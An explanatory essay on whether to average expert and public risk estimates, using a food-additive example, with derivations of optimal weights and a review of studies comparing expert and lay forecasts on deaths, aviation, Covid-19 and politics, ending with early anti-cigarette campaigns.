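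These comparisons are weak evidence about rare dangers. For 40% and 80%, the arithmetic mean is 60% and the geometric mean of odds is 62%, so ordinary questions barely separate the two rules. The ranking can also depend on the scoring method. Suppose that 1% of additives with estimates of 0.1% and 10% turn out to be harmful. The best achievable Brier score is 0.0099, and lower is better. The midpoint of 5.05% scores 0.0115, while upco's 0.011% scores 0.0100, close to the best possible even though the estimate is 90 times too low. A logarithmic score, which heavily penalises forecasters who gave a tiny probability to something that happened, reverses the order, with the midpoint 0.025 worse than the best possible score and upco 0.035 worse. The geometric mean does well on both scores here, but only because the example assumes a true rate of 1%.

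The post on aggregating forecasts also found that the weights mattered much more than the rule. For the additive, both matter. Giving the toxicologists 90% of the weight lowers the linear result from 5.05% to 1.09%, and the geometric result from 1.04% to 0.16%. Whether they deserve that much weight depends on the size of each group's errors and how closely those errors are correlated.

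## When does averaging beat following the experts?

Averaging the public's estimate with the experts' improves accuracy only if the public isn't much less accurate than the experts and tends to make different mistakes. For two sources, both conditions can be stated exactly.

### The break-even point

Suppose toxicologists and the public each estimate the risks of many additives, and neither group's estimates are too high or too low on average. An error is the difference between an estimate and the true risk, such as the share of additives of that kind that cause harm. The typical size of a group's errors is the square root of the average squared error. It is *s*₁ for the toxicologists and *s*₂, which is larger, for the public. The correlation between the two groups' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if one group's errors are always the same positive multiple of the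 other's.

1. If the groups' errors on one additive are *e*₁ and *e*₂, the midpoint's error is (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2.
2. Squaring this and averaging over many additives gives the midpoint's mean squared error, (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + 2ρ*s*₁*s*₂)/4.
3. The toxicologists' own mean squared error is *s*₁², so the midpoint beats them if *s*₂² + 2ρ*s*₁*s*₂ is less than 3*s*₁².
4. Dividing by *s*₁² and solving for the ratio of the two error sizes gives

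*s*₂/*s*₁ < −ρ + √(ρ² + 3).

If the errors are independent, the midpoint is more accurate than the toxicologists' estimate as long as the public's typical error is less than 1.73 times the toxicologists'. The limit falls to about 1.23 when the errors have a correlation of 0.6, and to 1.05 at 0.9. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) derives the same limit for independent errors, expressed as a ratio of 3 between the squared errors.

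The formula also works when the groups are biased, as long as *s*₁, *s*₂ and ρ measure errors from the truth rather than from each group's own average error. A mistake that both groups make raises ρ and makes averaging less useful.

### The best weight

The midpoint is rarely the best mixture. The weight on the public that minimises the mean squared error is

(*s*₁² − ρ*s*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2ρ*s*₁*s*₂).

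| Public's typical error, relative to the toxicologists' | Best weight on the public, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 31% | 23% | 7% |
| 2 times | 20% | 11% | −8% |
| 3 times | 10% | 1% | −13% |

When the public's errors are 1.5 times as large as the toxicologists' and independent of them, an average that gives the public's estimate 31% of the weight has a mean squared error 31% lower than the toxicologists' estimate alone. The midpoint lowers it by 19%. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.6, the best weighting lowers it by less than 1%, and the midpoint raises it by 26%.

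The best weight on the public's estimate reaches zero when ρ equals *s*₁/*s*₂, which is 2/3 if the public's errors are 1.5 times as large as the toxicologists'. Above that the weight is negative, and the best estimate is further from the public's figure than the toxicologists' estimate is. This makes sense if both groups err in the same direction and the public errs by more, because a public figure far above the toxicologists' then suggests that theirs is also too high. Hardly anyone knows the correlation well enough to use a negative weight, so zero is the safer choice.

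Misjudging the groups' relative accuracy reduces the accuracy of the weighted average only slightly if their errors are independent. Suppose the public's errors are twice as large, so its best weight is 20%. A reader who thinks they are only 1.5 times as large will use 31%, and one who thinks they are three times as large will use 10%. Both get a mean squared error about 15% below the toxicologists', compared with 20% below at the best weight. Bednarik and Schultze similarly found that when one person's error was 50% larger than another's, weighting beat simple averaging even if the person choosing the weights misjudged the difference by 50%.

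Overlooking a correlation between the two groups' errors is worse, and their model leaves correlation out. If the public's errors are twice as large as the toxicologists' and the correlation ρ is 0.6, a reader who assumes independence and gives the public's estimate 20% of the weight will have a mean squared error 18% higher than the toxicologists'.

### Rare risks

If the true risk is 1%, an estimate of 0.1% is off by less than one percentage point but too low by a factor of ten. The factor matters more for rare risks, so it is better to measure errors in log-odds and apply the weights to the log-odds, which amounts to geometric pooling.

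The log-odds midpoint between the toxicologists' original estimate of 1% and the public's 20% is 4.8%. If the public's typical error in log-odds is 1.5 times the toxicologists', the best estimate is 2.6% when the two groups' errors are independent and 1.2% when the errors have a correlation of 0.6.

The reader can't see either group's errors but can use the gap between their estimates to judge whether averaging is likely to help. If the two groups' errors are independent, the midpoint beats the toxicologists' estimate only when the toxicologists' typical error is more than half the typical gap. The odds implied by 20% are about 25 times those implied by 1%. If that gap is typical, the midpoint is better only if the toxicologists are typically wrong by a factor of at least five, in either direction. If the groups' errors have a correlation of 0.6, that factor rises to about 23. So a reader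 who splits such a wide gap is assuming that the toxicologists are very poor judges of their own subject.

### Bracketing

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* introduced the term "bracketing" for two estimates that fall on different sides of the truth.

If the additive's true risk is 5%, the toxicologists' estimate of 1% is 4 percentage points too low and the public's estimate of 20% is 15 points too high, an average error of 9.5 points. The midpoint, 10.5%, is off by only 5.5 points. If the true risk is 0.5%, both estimates are too high, by 0.5 and 19.5 points, and the average error and the midpoint's error are both 10 points. The midpoint's error is therefore smaller than the groups' average error when one estimate is too low and the other too high, and the same when both are wrong in the same direction.

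Even when the two groups' estimates bracket the truth, the midpoint can be less accurate than the better group's estimate. If the true risk is 5%, the toxicologists are off by 4 points and the midpoint is off by more, because the truth is less than a quarter of the way from the toxicologists' estimate to the public's.

Estimates with highly correlated errors seldom bracket the truth. If two sources are unbiased and their errors are normally distributed, their estimates bracket it half the time when the errors are independent and about 30% of the time when the correlation is 0.6. In the experiments in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, participants answered each question twice, and some gave the second answer from the viewpoint of someone who disagreed with them. Taking that viewpoint raised the share of pairs that bracketed the truth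 from 21% to 36% in one experiment and from 18% to 42% in another. But an estimate on the other side of the truth can still be too far away to help, and averaging after taking the disagreeing viewpoint gave no overall benefit in the first experiment.

### Why thousands of people can be one source

Jack Soll, who studies judgment at Duke University, asks his students how many dollars' worth of nickels fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. Their answers range from $20 to $2,000 but average $70, and the right answer is $69, according to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. One randomly chosen person's answer is off by $45 on average, while the average of two people's answers is off by $35 and that of three people's by $30. Going from one person to two improves accuracy as much as going from 10 to 50.

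The students' average was so good because their errors went both ways. A larger sample removes this kind of individual noise, but it can't remove shared bias, an error that everyone in the group makes. If each person's own noise has a typical size σ and the shared error is *b*, the mean squared error of the average of *n* people is

*b*² + σ²/*n*.

Suppose the public's estimates of the odds of harm vary randomly around the true value, typically by a factor of ten, and alarming news coverage has also tripled every estimate. One person's typical error is then a factor of about 13. Averaging the log-odds of ten people reduces it to 3.7, averaging a hundred reduces it to 3.1, and averaging 1,500 reduces it to 3.0. Adding more people cannot reduce it below 3, because averaging does not remove the error they all share.

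In the formulas above, then, a public of thousands counts as one source with one error, and so does a panel of toxicologists. Weighting by headcount would be a serious mistake. If the Canadian survey's 150 toxicologists had given an average estimate of 1% and its 1,506 members of the public an average of 20%, weighting every respondent equally would have given the public 91% of the weight and produced a combined estimate of 18%.

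### Averaging or choosing

Following the experts makes sense only if you can tell who they are. Soll and Richard Larrick included this condition in a model of when to average two opinions and when to choose one. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) explain in *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* that the better strategy depends on the two sources' relative accuracy, how often their estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, and how likely you are to pick the more accurate source. If the estimates fall on opposite sides often enough, averaging is better even for someone who always picks the more accurate source.

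Averaging is attractive in a wider range of cases when people might pick the wrong source to follow. Suppose one source's errors are twice as large as the other's and independent of them. Always following the better source is more accurate than using the midpoint, but someone who picks the worse source more than about 8% of the time would do better with the midpoint. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, that threshold rises to 28%.

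People seem to choose one estimate too often when they could average. In one of Soll and Larrick's studies, participants gave an estimate, saw another person's, and could then revise their own. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) reports that they kept their own estimate 36.1% of the time, switched to the other person's 10.0% of the time and roughly averaged the two only 17.5% of the time. Bednarik and Schultze report that, across four experiments, people who often averaged were in most cases more accurate than people who often chose. A more recent experiment, reported in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, found extensive averaging, possibly because all of its items were essentially the same judgment, whereas Soll and Larrick's questions varied.

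Many people misunderstand what averaging does. Mannes and colleagues described five forecasters who were typically off by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people, and asked 96 adults how far off the average of the five forecasts would be. Sixty-seven answered 30, as though errors in opposite directions never cancelled.

None of this supports averaging toxicologists' judgments with the public's. In Soll and Larrick's model, choosing one source is better than averaging when differences in ability are large and easy to see, and its advantage is greater when the two sources share a bias. Even someone who has never met either group can be fairly sure that toxicologists know more about toxicology than the public does.

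Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) conclude in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* that nearly all crowds are wise, even biased ones, which sounds more favourable to crowds. They call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has a smaller expected squared error than the judgment of one member picked at random, where the pick may favour the more skilled. When they reanalysed a sports-betting experiment with systematically biased participants, the crowd was not particularly accurate but still did better than its individual members. They make an exception for cases in which someone can identify the best member with certainty, and the additive case comes close to that.

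One of their results does favour listening to outsiders. The best person to add to a crowd is the one whose errors differ most from everyone else's, who may be less skilled. Suppose the reader has one panel of toxicologists and can add either a second panel, equally accurate but with errors correlated at 0.8 with the first, or an independent group whose errors are 1.5 times as large. Averaging with the second panel cuts the mean squared error by 10%, while averaging with the less accurate group cuts it by 19%. But the less accurate group is worth adding only if it is independent, so its members need information or methods of their own. A public that follows the same news as everyone else may have neither.

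### Small groups of top performers

A middle option between following one expert and averaging everyone is to average a few people with good records. Mannes and colleagues tested this on two collections of data. One had about 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, made by nearly 1,400 participants in laboratory studies and divided into 40 datasets. The other had about 28,000 professional forecasts of six US economic indicators between 1969 and 2009. They ranked people by their accuracy in either the last round or all earlier rounds, then scored each strategy on the next round. The table gives each strategy's error as a percentage of the average individual's, so lower is better. The rows for small groups average the results for groups of two to ten members.

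| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average everyone | 63% | 79% |
| Follow the best person in the last round | 88% | 85% |
| Follow the best person over all earlier rounds | 75% | 90% |
| Average a small group, ranked on the last round | 66% | 74% |
| Average a small group, ranked on all earlier rounds | 58% | 76% |

Following the one person with the best past record did badly in both collections. One economist was the most accurate of a *Wall Street Journal* panel of about 50 in the second half of 2005, but his next forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. Averaging a small group reduces the risk of relying on someone who was just lucky. For the economic forecasts, averaging the three most accurate people from the last round was enough to beat the whole panel's average.

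Larger tournaments had similar results. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared prediction markets with polls of forecasters, and in both, small, elite crowds outperformed larger, less select ones. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, 1,233 people forecast almost 200 current events. A model that gave weight only to people who had improved the crowd's forecasts did better than unweighted averages.

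These results count against adding the public to a panel of experts just to make it larger, since adding weaker judges to a small group of good ones tends to make the group's average less accurate. They also limit what experts can claim, because the researchers selected people for measured accuracy, whereas toxicologists are usually chosen for a panel because of their training and reputation. The case for ignoring the public would be strongest if the toxicologists had done well on earlier questions with known answers.

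### Weighting experts by performance

Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which engineers and public health agencies have used since the 1980s, includes that sort of test. Along with the questions that nobody can answer yet, experts answer calibration questions from their own field, to which the analysts know the answers or will soon learn them. One such question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

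For each quantity, every expert gives a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the truth. One score measures whether about 90% of the true values fall inside the expert's ranges. Another is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores, and experts whose ranges are too unreliable get no weight.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies, each with 4 to 21 experts who answered 7 to 17 calibration questions. Performance weights did better in 32 studies, but this was an easy test because the same questions had been used to set the weights. The researchers therefore used cross-validation, setting the weights with 80% of the questions, scoring the result on the rest, and repeating this for different splits. Performance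 weights still did better in 26 studies. Robert Clemen had earlier checked 14 older studies and found that performance weights did better in only 9, which could easily be chance.

By 2020 the collection had grown to 49 studies with 530 experts. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) found that performance weights did better in 42 of them. To test whether good scores were only luck, they also shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel. Experts' scores differed more in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, so some experts really are better than their colleagues.

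The advantage of performance weights over equal weights is smaller than their record of 42 wins out of 49 implies. On questions that had not been used to set the weights, equal weights had the better average score for statistical accuracy, 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights won overall because their ranges were narrower, on a scoring system that Cooke designed. For single best estimates, averaging the experts' middle estimates equally produced errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did. Those errors were also 1.46 times as large as the errors from giving every expert equal weight, combining their full ranges and then taking the middle. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were, and the performance weights added about 13%.

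All of these studies weighted experts against other experts. The same test could settle how much weight the public deserves on additives if the toxicologists and a sample of the public both answered questions about chemicals whose effects later became clear.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists who combine forecasts have long noticed that a simple average often beats an average weighted by past accuracy. They call this the forecast combination puzzle, and it seems to support splitting the difference.

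The usual explanation is that estimated weights contain errors. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis with showing that a simple average can do better than one weighted using estimates from the data if the best weights are close to equal. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that estimated weights can even be further from the best weights than equal weights are. It also notes that the economy sometimes changes abruptly, which makes past accuracy a poor guide.

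In the following example, a weight estimated from past cases beats equal weights only after about 20 cases. Suppose one source's errors are 1.2 times as large as the other's, and the two sources' errors have a correlation of 0.6. The best weight on the worse source is 28%, so equal weights are off by 22 percentage points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a weight estimated from ten past cases will typically be off by 34 points. With ten cases, the estimated weight gives a mean squared error 1.04 times that of the better source alone, compared with 0.97 times for equal weights.

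Now suppose the worse source's errors are three times as large as the other's and independent of them. A weight estimated from ten past cases gives a mean squared error of 1.01, compared with 2.50 for equal weights. Even a weight estimated from four cases would beat equal weights on average.

According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), equal weights are exactly right in the special case where all the forecasts have errors of the same size and every pair has the same correlation. The proof in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) assumes that the forecasts perform equally well on average. Equal performance is a reasonable starting assumption for professional economists who study the same data with similar methods, but it would be a strange one for toxicologists and a random sample of shoppers.

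There is also less to estimate with two groups than with a panel of 50 economists. Bednarik and Schultze point out that two sources need only one weight, which leaves less room for errors to build up. A rough judgment that the public's errors are two or three times as large as the toxicologists' is enough to rule out the midpoint, even if it doesn't settle whether the public should get 10% of the weight or none.

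## How accurate have experts and laypeople been?

Researchers can test whether averaging expert and lay estimates would have helped only by asking both groups questions whose answers later become known, and few have done so. Their tests cover causes of death, aviation accidents, Covid-19 and world politics. None covers food additives, so the results apply to the additive case only by analogy.

### How laypeople judge causes of death

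In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) compared lay judgments of 41 causes of death with official US statistics. In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters judged which cause in each of 106 pairs killed more people, and how many times more.

The students chose the right cause 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Both groups were usually right when one cause was at least twice as common as the other. They were much worse at estimating how many times more common it was. The median student was off by a factor of 22.5 on average, and the median League member by a factor of 17.6. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of students and 23% of League members thought strokes killed more.

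In another experiment, 39 students learned the annual death toll from motor vehicle accidents and then estimated the toll from each of the other causes. The table gives the geometric means of their estimates for some of these causes.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Students' estimate | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 190 times too high |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 8 times too high |
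| Floods | 205 | 863 | 4 times too high |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2 times too low |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 18 times too low |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 28 times too low |

These students tended to overestimate the death tolls of causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and to underestimate the rest, so their estimates covered far too narrow a range. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the students' estimates for the two differed by a factor of only 68.

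News coverage may explain some of the errors. The researchers checked 184 issues of the local newspaper and found that it reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. It reported no deaths from diabetes. Telling people about such biases didn't help them correct their answers.

The two groups in the first experiment also made much the same mistakes. Both understated large differences between causes, and after the researchers adjusted for that tendency, the groups' remaining errors still had a correlation of .90. League members knew slightly more than students, but averaging the two groups' answers would have removed little of the error because both groups were wrong about the same causes.

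### Have experts done better?

That study included no experts. Wright, Bolger and Rowe report in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (2009) that the psychologist James Shanteau suggested at the time giving the task to people whose work involves such deaths, like life insurance analysts. Nobody did for more than 20 years. Meanwhile, the belief that experts judge risks more accurately than laypeople rested mainly on the 15 risk assessors in *Rating the Risks*. That study wasn't a fair test of accuracy because its lay groups probably weren't rating deaths alone.

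In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judged risks more accurately than laypeople. They also argued that social and demographic differences between the two groups might explain some of their disagreement. For example, in a later survey about the millennium computer bug, 93% of the experts were men, compared with 63% of the laypeople, and the experts were more than twice as likely to be highly educated.

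The review supports only limited conclusions about accuracy, because most of its nine studies never compared either group's answers with the truth. Those studies couldn't have shown that experts were more accurate even if they were. In one of them, undergraduates and professional analysts gave similar ratings of countries' political risk, but both groups could have been wrong.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, ran a test like the one Shanteau had suggested. They asked life insurance underwriters and university students how likely people were to die from various conditions, and how likely someone with each condition was to die from it. The underwriters did slightly better on several measures. Both groups ranked the conditions fairly well but overestimated the chances of death, and the students' direct estimates of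 those chances were no worse than the underwriters'.

The underwriters had a clearer advantage when judging how many times deadlier one condition was than another. Even then, both groups underestimated the differences, as the students and League members had in 1978.

Underwriters and students were about equally accurate on the direct estimates, and both groups' estimates were generally too high. Splitting the difference would therefore have done little harm or good, since the average would usually have been too high as well. Someone who knew about this shared bias would have done better to lower both estimates.

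Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, found a larger difference between experienced and trainee helicopter pilots in the Turkish army. The 36 experienced pilots had flown an average of 2,412 hours, and the 28 trainees an average of 55. All were men who had attended the same academy and flying school, which removed many of the differences that Rowe and Wright had worried about. Both groups rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings with how often each kind had occurred.

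The average correlation between an individual's ratings and the true frequencies was 0.29 for the experienced pilots and −0.04 for the trainees. The trainees rated some of the rarest incidents much higher than the experienced pilots did. They gave lightning strikes 69 and birdstrikes 46, compared with 49 and 30 from the experienced pilots. The records listed no incidents of either kind. The researchers suggest that instructors may have caused the trainees' high ratings by spending about as much time on rare failures as on common ones.

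The published ratings also allow a rough test of splitting the difference. The experienced pilots' average ratings have a correlation of 0.47 with the true frequencies, and the trainees' have a correlation of 0.26. The midpoint between the two groups' averages has a correlation of 0.40, better than the trainees' but worse than the pilots'.

The trainees had already studied flight safety, so this isn't a test of the general public. The ratings also weren't probabilities. Pilots gave higher ratings to incidents they thought more likely to injure or kill someone, even when those incidents were no more frequent, so part of the gap between their ratings and the true frequencies wasn't error.

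### Covid-19 in the United Kingdom

The most direct comparison of expert and lay forecasts is Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, which surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public, nearly all of them between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. Both groups forecast four quantities for the end of the year. The table adds the midpoint between the two groups' median answers.

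| Quantity | Experts | Public | Midpoint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4,000,000 | 250,000 | 2,125,000 | about 6,400,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 30 | about 4.6 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 24.8 | about 11.8 |

On all four questions, the experts' median was closer to the outcome than either the public's median or the midpoint between the two. On the first three, both groups were wrong in the same direction, so giving the public any weight would have increased the error.

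The experts were too low and the public too high only on the last question. The best weight on the public's figure there was about 7.5%, and any weight above 15% would have made the estimate worse than the experts' own. But a reader couldn't have known beforehand to use that weight only on this question. On the worldwide death rate, the same 7.5% weight would have raised the estimate from 10 to 13 per 1,000, further from the actual outcome of 4.6.

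The experts' medians were typically wrong by a factor of 1.9 and the public's by a factor of 9. On a logarithmic scale, the public's errors were over three times as large as the experts', and the two sets of errors had a correlation of about 0.75. At that correlation, the midpoint is more accurate than the experts' median only if the public's errors are less than 1.14 times as large as the experts'. The public's errors were far above that threshold, but these figures come from four related questions about one epidemic, so they can't be assumed to hold for other risks.

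The public thought that the virus would infect far fewer people than the experts did, and that it would kill a much larger share of those infected. Like the students in 1978, members of the public overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. The experts made the same mistake, but less severely, on three of the four questions.

Even the 524 laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test gave median estimates of 25,000 deaths and 800,000 infections, which were further from the outcomes than the experts' estimates. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have done well on the death rates because they had already seen early estimates of them.

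Participants also gave a range for each answer that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth. Well-judged ranges would have contained it about 75% of the time, but neither group came close:

| Quantity | Experts' ranges that contained the outcome | Public's ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 42% | 10% |
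| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 57% | 20% |

The experts deserved more trust than the public, but much less than they placed in themselves. Combining their answers reduced the error on infections but not on deaths. For infections, the median error of individual experts was about 5.6 million, while their median answer was off by 2.4 million. For deaths, both figures were 45,346 because most of the experts had guessed too low.

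Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media, and those experts may not have been the people who advised the government. The outcomes for infections and death rates are themselves estimates, from a team at Imperial College London. But the public's errors were so large that modest corrections to those estimates wouldn't change which group was more accurate.

*Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a separate British survey from March 2020, similarly found that healthcare workers predicted the pandemic better than other respondents but that both groups underestimated it.

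Specialists in infectious disease have also made inaccurate forecasts. In mid-March 2020, 18 American modellers forecast how many Covid-19 cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. The actual number was higher than 15 of them had thought plausible. Yet published forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak had often been too high, and even among the "best case" forecasts, four of seven predicted too many deaths. A reader therefore couldn't have corrected the Covid-19 forecasts by assuming that epidemiologists always err in the same direction.

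### Where non-specialists come close

Some people without specialist training forecast epidemics well. Recchia and colleagues note that practised forecasters on Metaculus appear to have outperformed infectious disease modellers on several Covid-19 questions. They did worse than experts on another question. In early May 2020, a panel of experts gave a median forecast of 256,000 American deaths by the end of the year, and the Metaculus forecasters gave 197,000. The official count was 379,705, so both forecasts were again too low, and their midpoint would have been less accurate than the experts' figure.

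*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (October 2025) describes three earlier studies that compared human forecasts with those of mathematical and statistical models. People tended to do better than the models at predicting cases of influenza-like illness and Covid-19, but in the two Covid-19 studies they did worse than a combination of models at predicting deaths. Including only forecasts from self-declared experts didn't change these results. However, volunteers for such studies don't represent the public, and many have had practice at forecasting.

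The psychologist Philip Tetlock produced the most famous evidence against expert forecasters. Over nearly 20 years, he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists (*Forecasting tournaments*, 2014). Participants usually divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, holding or gaining ground at the next election (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). Tetlock scored them on calibration (whether events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time) and discrimination (whether they gave higher probabilities to the events that happened).

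According to a chapter summary by the investment research firm CXO Advisory, experts in the study outperformed university undergraduates, who were the closest thing in the study to laypeople. But the experts did only about as well as "dilettantes", sophisticated professionals forecasting outside their own field, and both groups were barely better than random guessing. This result is more limited than the claim people often cite the study to prove, that experts know no more than anyone else about the future.

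Experts and dilettantes both overestimated the probability of rare events, and experts overestimated it more. Moving an expert's estimate of those events towards the dilettantes' would have improved it, although using the dilettantes' estimate alone would have been better still. This doesn't support raising the toxicologists' 1% towards the public's 20% in the additive case, because the dilettantes were more accurate by giving lower estimates than the experts, and the public's estimate is higher than the toxicologists'.

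Philip Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that his major finding was that political experts are seriously overconfident. The most overconfident experts also tended to give more media interviews and advise policymakers more often. People who know experts mainly from the news may therefore hear from unusually overconfident ones, and a survey of a whole profession is a better guide to what its members think.

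### When experience makes people accurate

Why did experience help the helicopter pilots more than the underwriters? Two psychologists with opposite reputations proposed an answer. Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein for studying how firefighters and other professionals use it well. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that two conditions are necessary for skilled intuition:

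- The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues about what will happen.
- People must have enough practice and feedback to learn those cues.

A nurse on a newborn ward can learn to recognise an infection before blood tests confirm it, because there are early signs and the nurse soon finds out which babies were ill. Stock pickers get plenty of feedback but have few reliable cues, because prices already reflect what other traders know. Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting similarly failed because large historical events are too complex to predict. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) searched Tetlock's old data for exceptions, concentrating on slow-moving questions where forecasters had a better chance, such as whether borders would change or countries would acquire nuclear weapons.

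The underwriters lacked feedback. According to Wright and colleagues, their trainers judged them by how closely they agreed with senior underwriters, not by whether the people they assessed later died. A customer might die 20 years into a 25-year policy, too late for the underwriter to learn much from it. Helicopter accidents are also rare, but the army investigated each one and sent every unit a report on its causes, which pilots discussed. These detailed investigations seem to have partly made up for the lack of frequent feedback.

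The Covid-19 forecasters were dealing with a new virus, so they had little chance to learn from similar forecasts. Small differences in how fast it spread also led to huge differences in the number of infections by December. Weather forecasters make predictions every day and soon see the results, and their probabilities are among the best calibrated of any profession.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early-20th-century physician who seemed to be good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked patients by feeling their tongues, and he gave them the disease because he didn't wash his hands in between.

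Skill in one task doesn't guarantee skill in a related one. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail, and auditors may be better at checking accounts than at spotting fraud. Toxicologists may likewise be better at judging acute poisoning than long-term cancer risk. They can quickly find out whether they were right about a chemical that causes immediate poisoning, but they may never find out whether an additive slightly raises the risk of cancer decades later. Their record on acute poisoning would then be weak evidence that their 1% estimate is accurate.

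These conditions apply to intuition, but a panel can also use animal experiments, medical records and calculations, which matter most where feedback is poor. In almost all of the roughly 20 studies that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954, simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and reoffending more accurately than human judges did. Tetlock's forecasters were also far less accurate than the better statistical models. If the toxicologists' 1% is only a hunch, a reader can check it against how often similar additives have turned out to be harmful.

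Poor feedback is also a good reason to doubt that the experts' estimate is precise. The Covid-19 experts' ranges were much too narrow, and a toxicologist's range of 0.5% to 2% may be too narrow as well. But the true figure could lie below that range as well as above it, and the public has had even less feedback on additives than toxicologists have.

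## Did the public see the dangers of tobacco, leaded petrol and mad cow disease first?

The forecasting studies mostly favour experts, so people who want lay judgment to count for more tend to argue from history, usually citing tobacco, leaded petrol and mad cow disease. In each case, doctors or officials played down a danger that worried other people and turned out to be real. If ordinary people saw these dangers first, someone judging the risk in 1900, 1925 or 1990 would have done better by moving from the expert view towards the public's.

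An early fear that came true doesn't by itself prove that the public saw the danger first. People may fear a product for reasons that would apply equally to a harmless one. Or they may have learned the fear from experts who disagreed with the official view, in which case the reader could have consulted those experts directly.

### The early campaign against cigarettes

Opposition to smoking is much older than the evidence that it kills. *Smoking*, a short item in a medical journal in 1868, called smoking a filthy and selfish practice that led to drunkenness. Once factories began making cheap cigarettes, the complaints became more specific. *The Deadly(?) Cigarette*, an editorial from 1898, listed two main charges: that cigarettes contained poisons other than tobacco and that they drove people mad. Some doctors believed the rumours too. *Cigarettes and the Boys* (1906), another medical editorial,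 claimed that manufacturers often loaded cigarettes with drugs and made them from cigar stumps and street scrapings.

Lucy Page Gaston, a temperance campaigner, founded the Anti-Cigarette League in Chicago in 1899. Washington state had already banned the sale of cigarettes in 1893, and about fifteen states had passed such bans by the early 1920s. All had repealed them by the end of 1927. Campaigners talked about health, but they worried mostly that cigarettes corrupted boys and led them to drink and crime.

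Most doctors who wrote about smoking agreed that children shouldn't do it. *The Tobacco Habit among the Young* described opinion on that point as unanimous in 1897, when parts of Germany and the United States already prohibited smoking under the age of 18. They agreed less about adults. According to *The Truth about Cigarettes*, an 1898 editorial, eminent physicians from across the country saw little truth in the general clamour against cigarettes. Chemists had analysed American cigarettes and found only tobacco and paper.

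The chemists were right that cigarettes contained no opium, so splitting the difference with campaigners who claimed otherwise would have led someone further from the truth. But the chemists' finding that nobody had added a poison to the tobacco left open whether the smoke itself was poisonous.

Smokers could notice that they coughed and ran out of breath, and people were calling cigarettes "coffin nails" well before 1900. That experience gave campaigners real evidence that smoking was harmful, but not that it caused lung cancer. The disease was rare at the time and takes decades to develop, so nobody could have linked it to cigarettes by watching the neighbours.

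The moral objections are much weaker evidence, because campaigners would probably have made them even if tobacco were harmless. John Harvey Kellogg, a physician and a prominent opponent of tobacco, also condemned coffee, tea and spices. Suppose reformers had a 90% chance of denouncing cigarettes if they were deadly and an 80% chance if they were harmless. Their denunciation would raise a reader's credence that cigarettes were deadly from 10% to just 11%.

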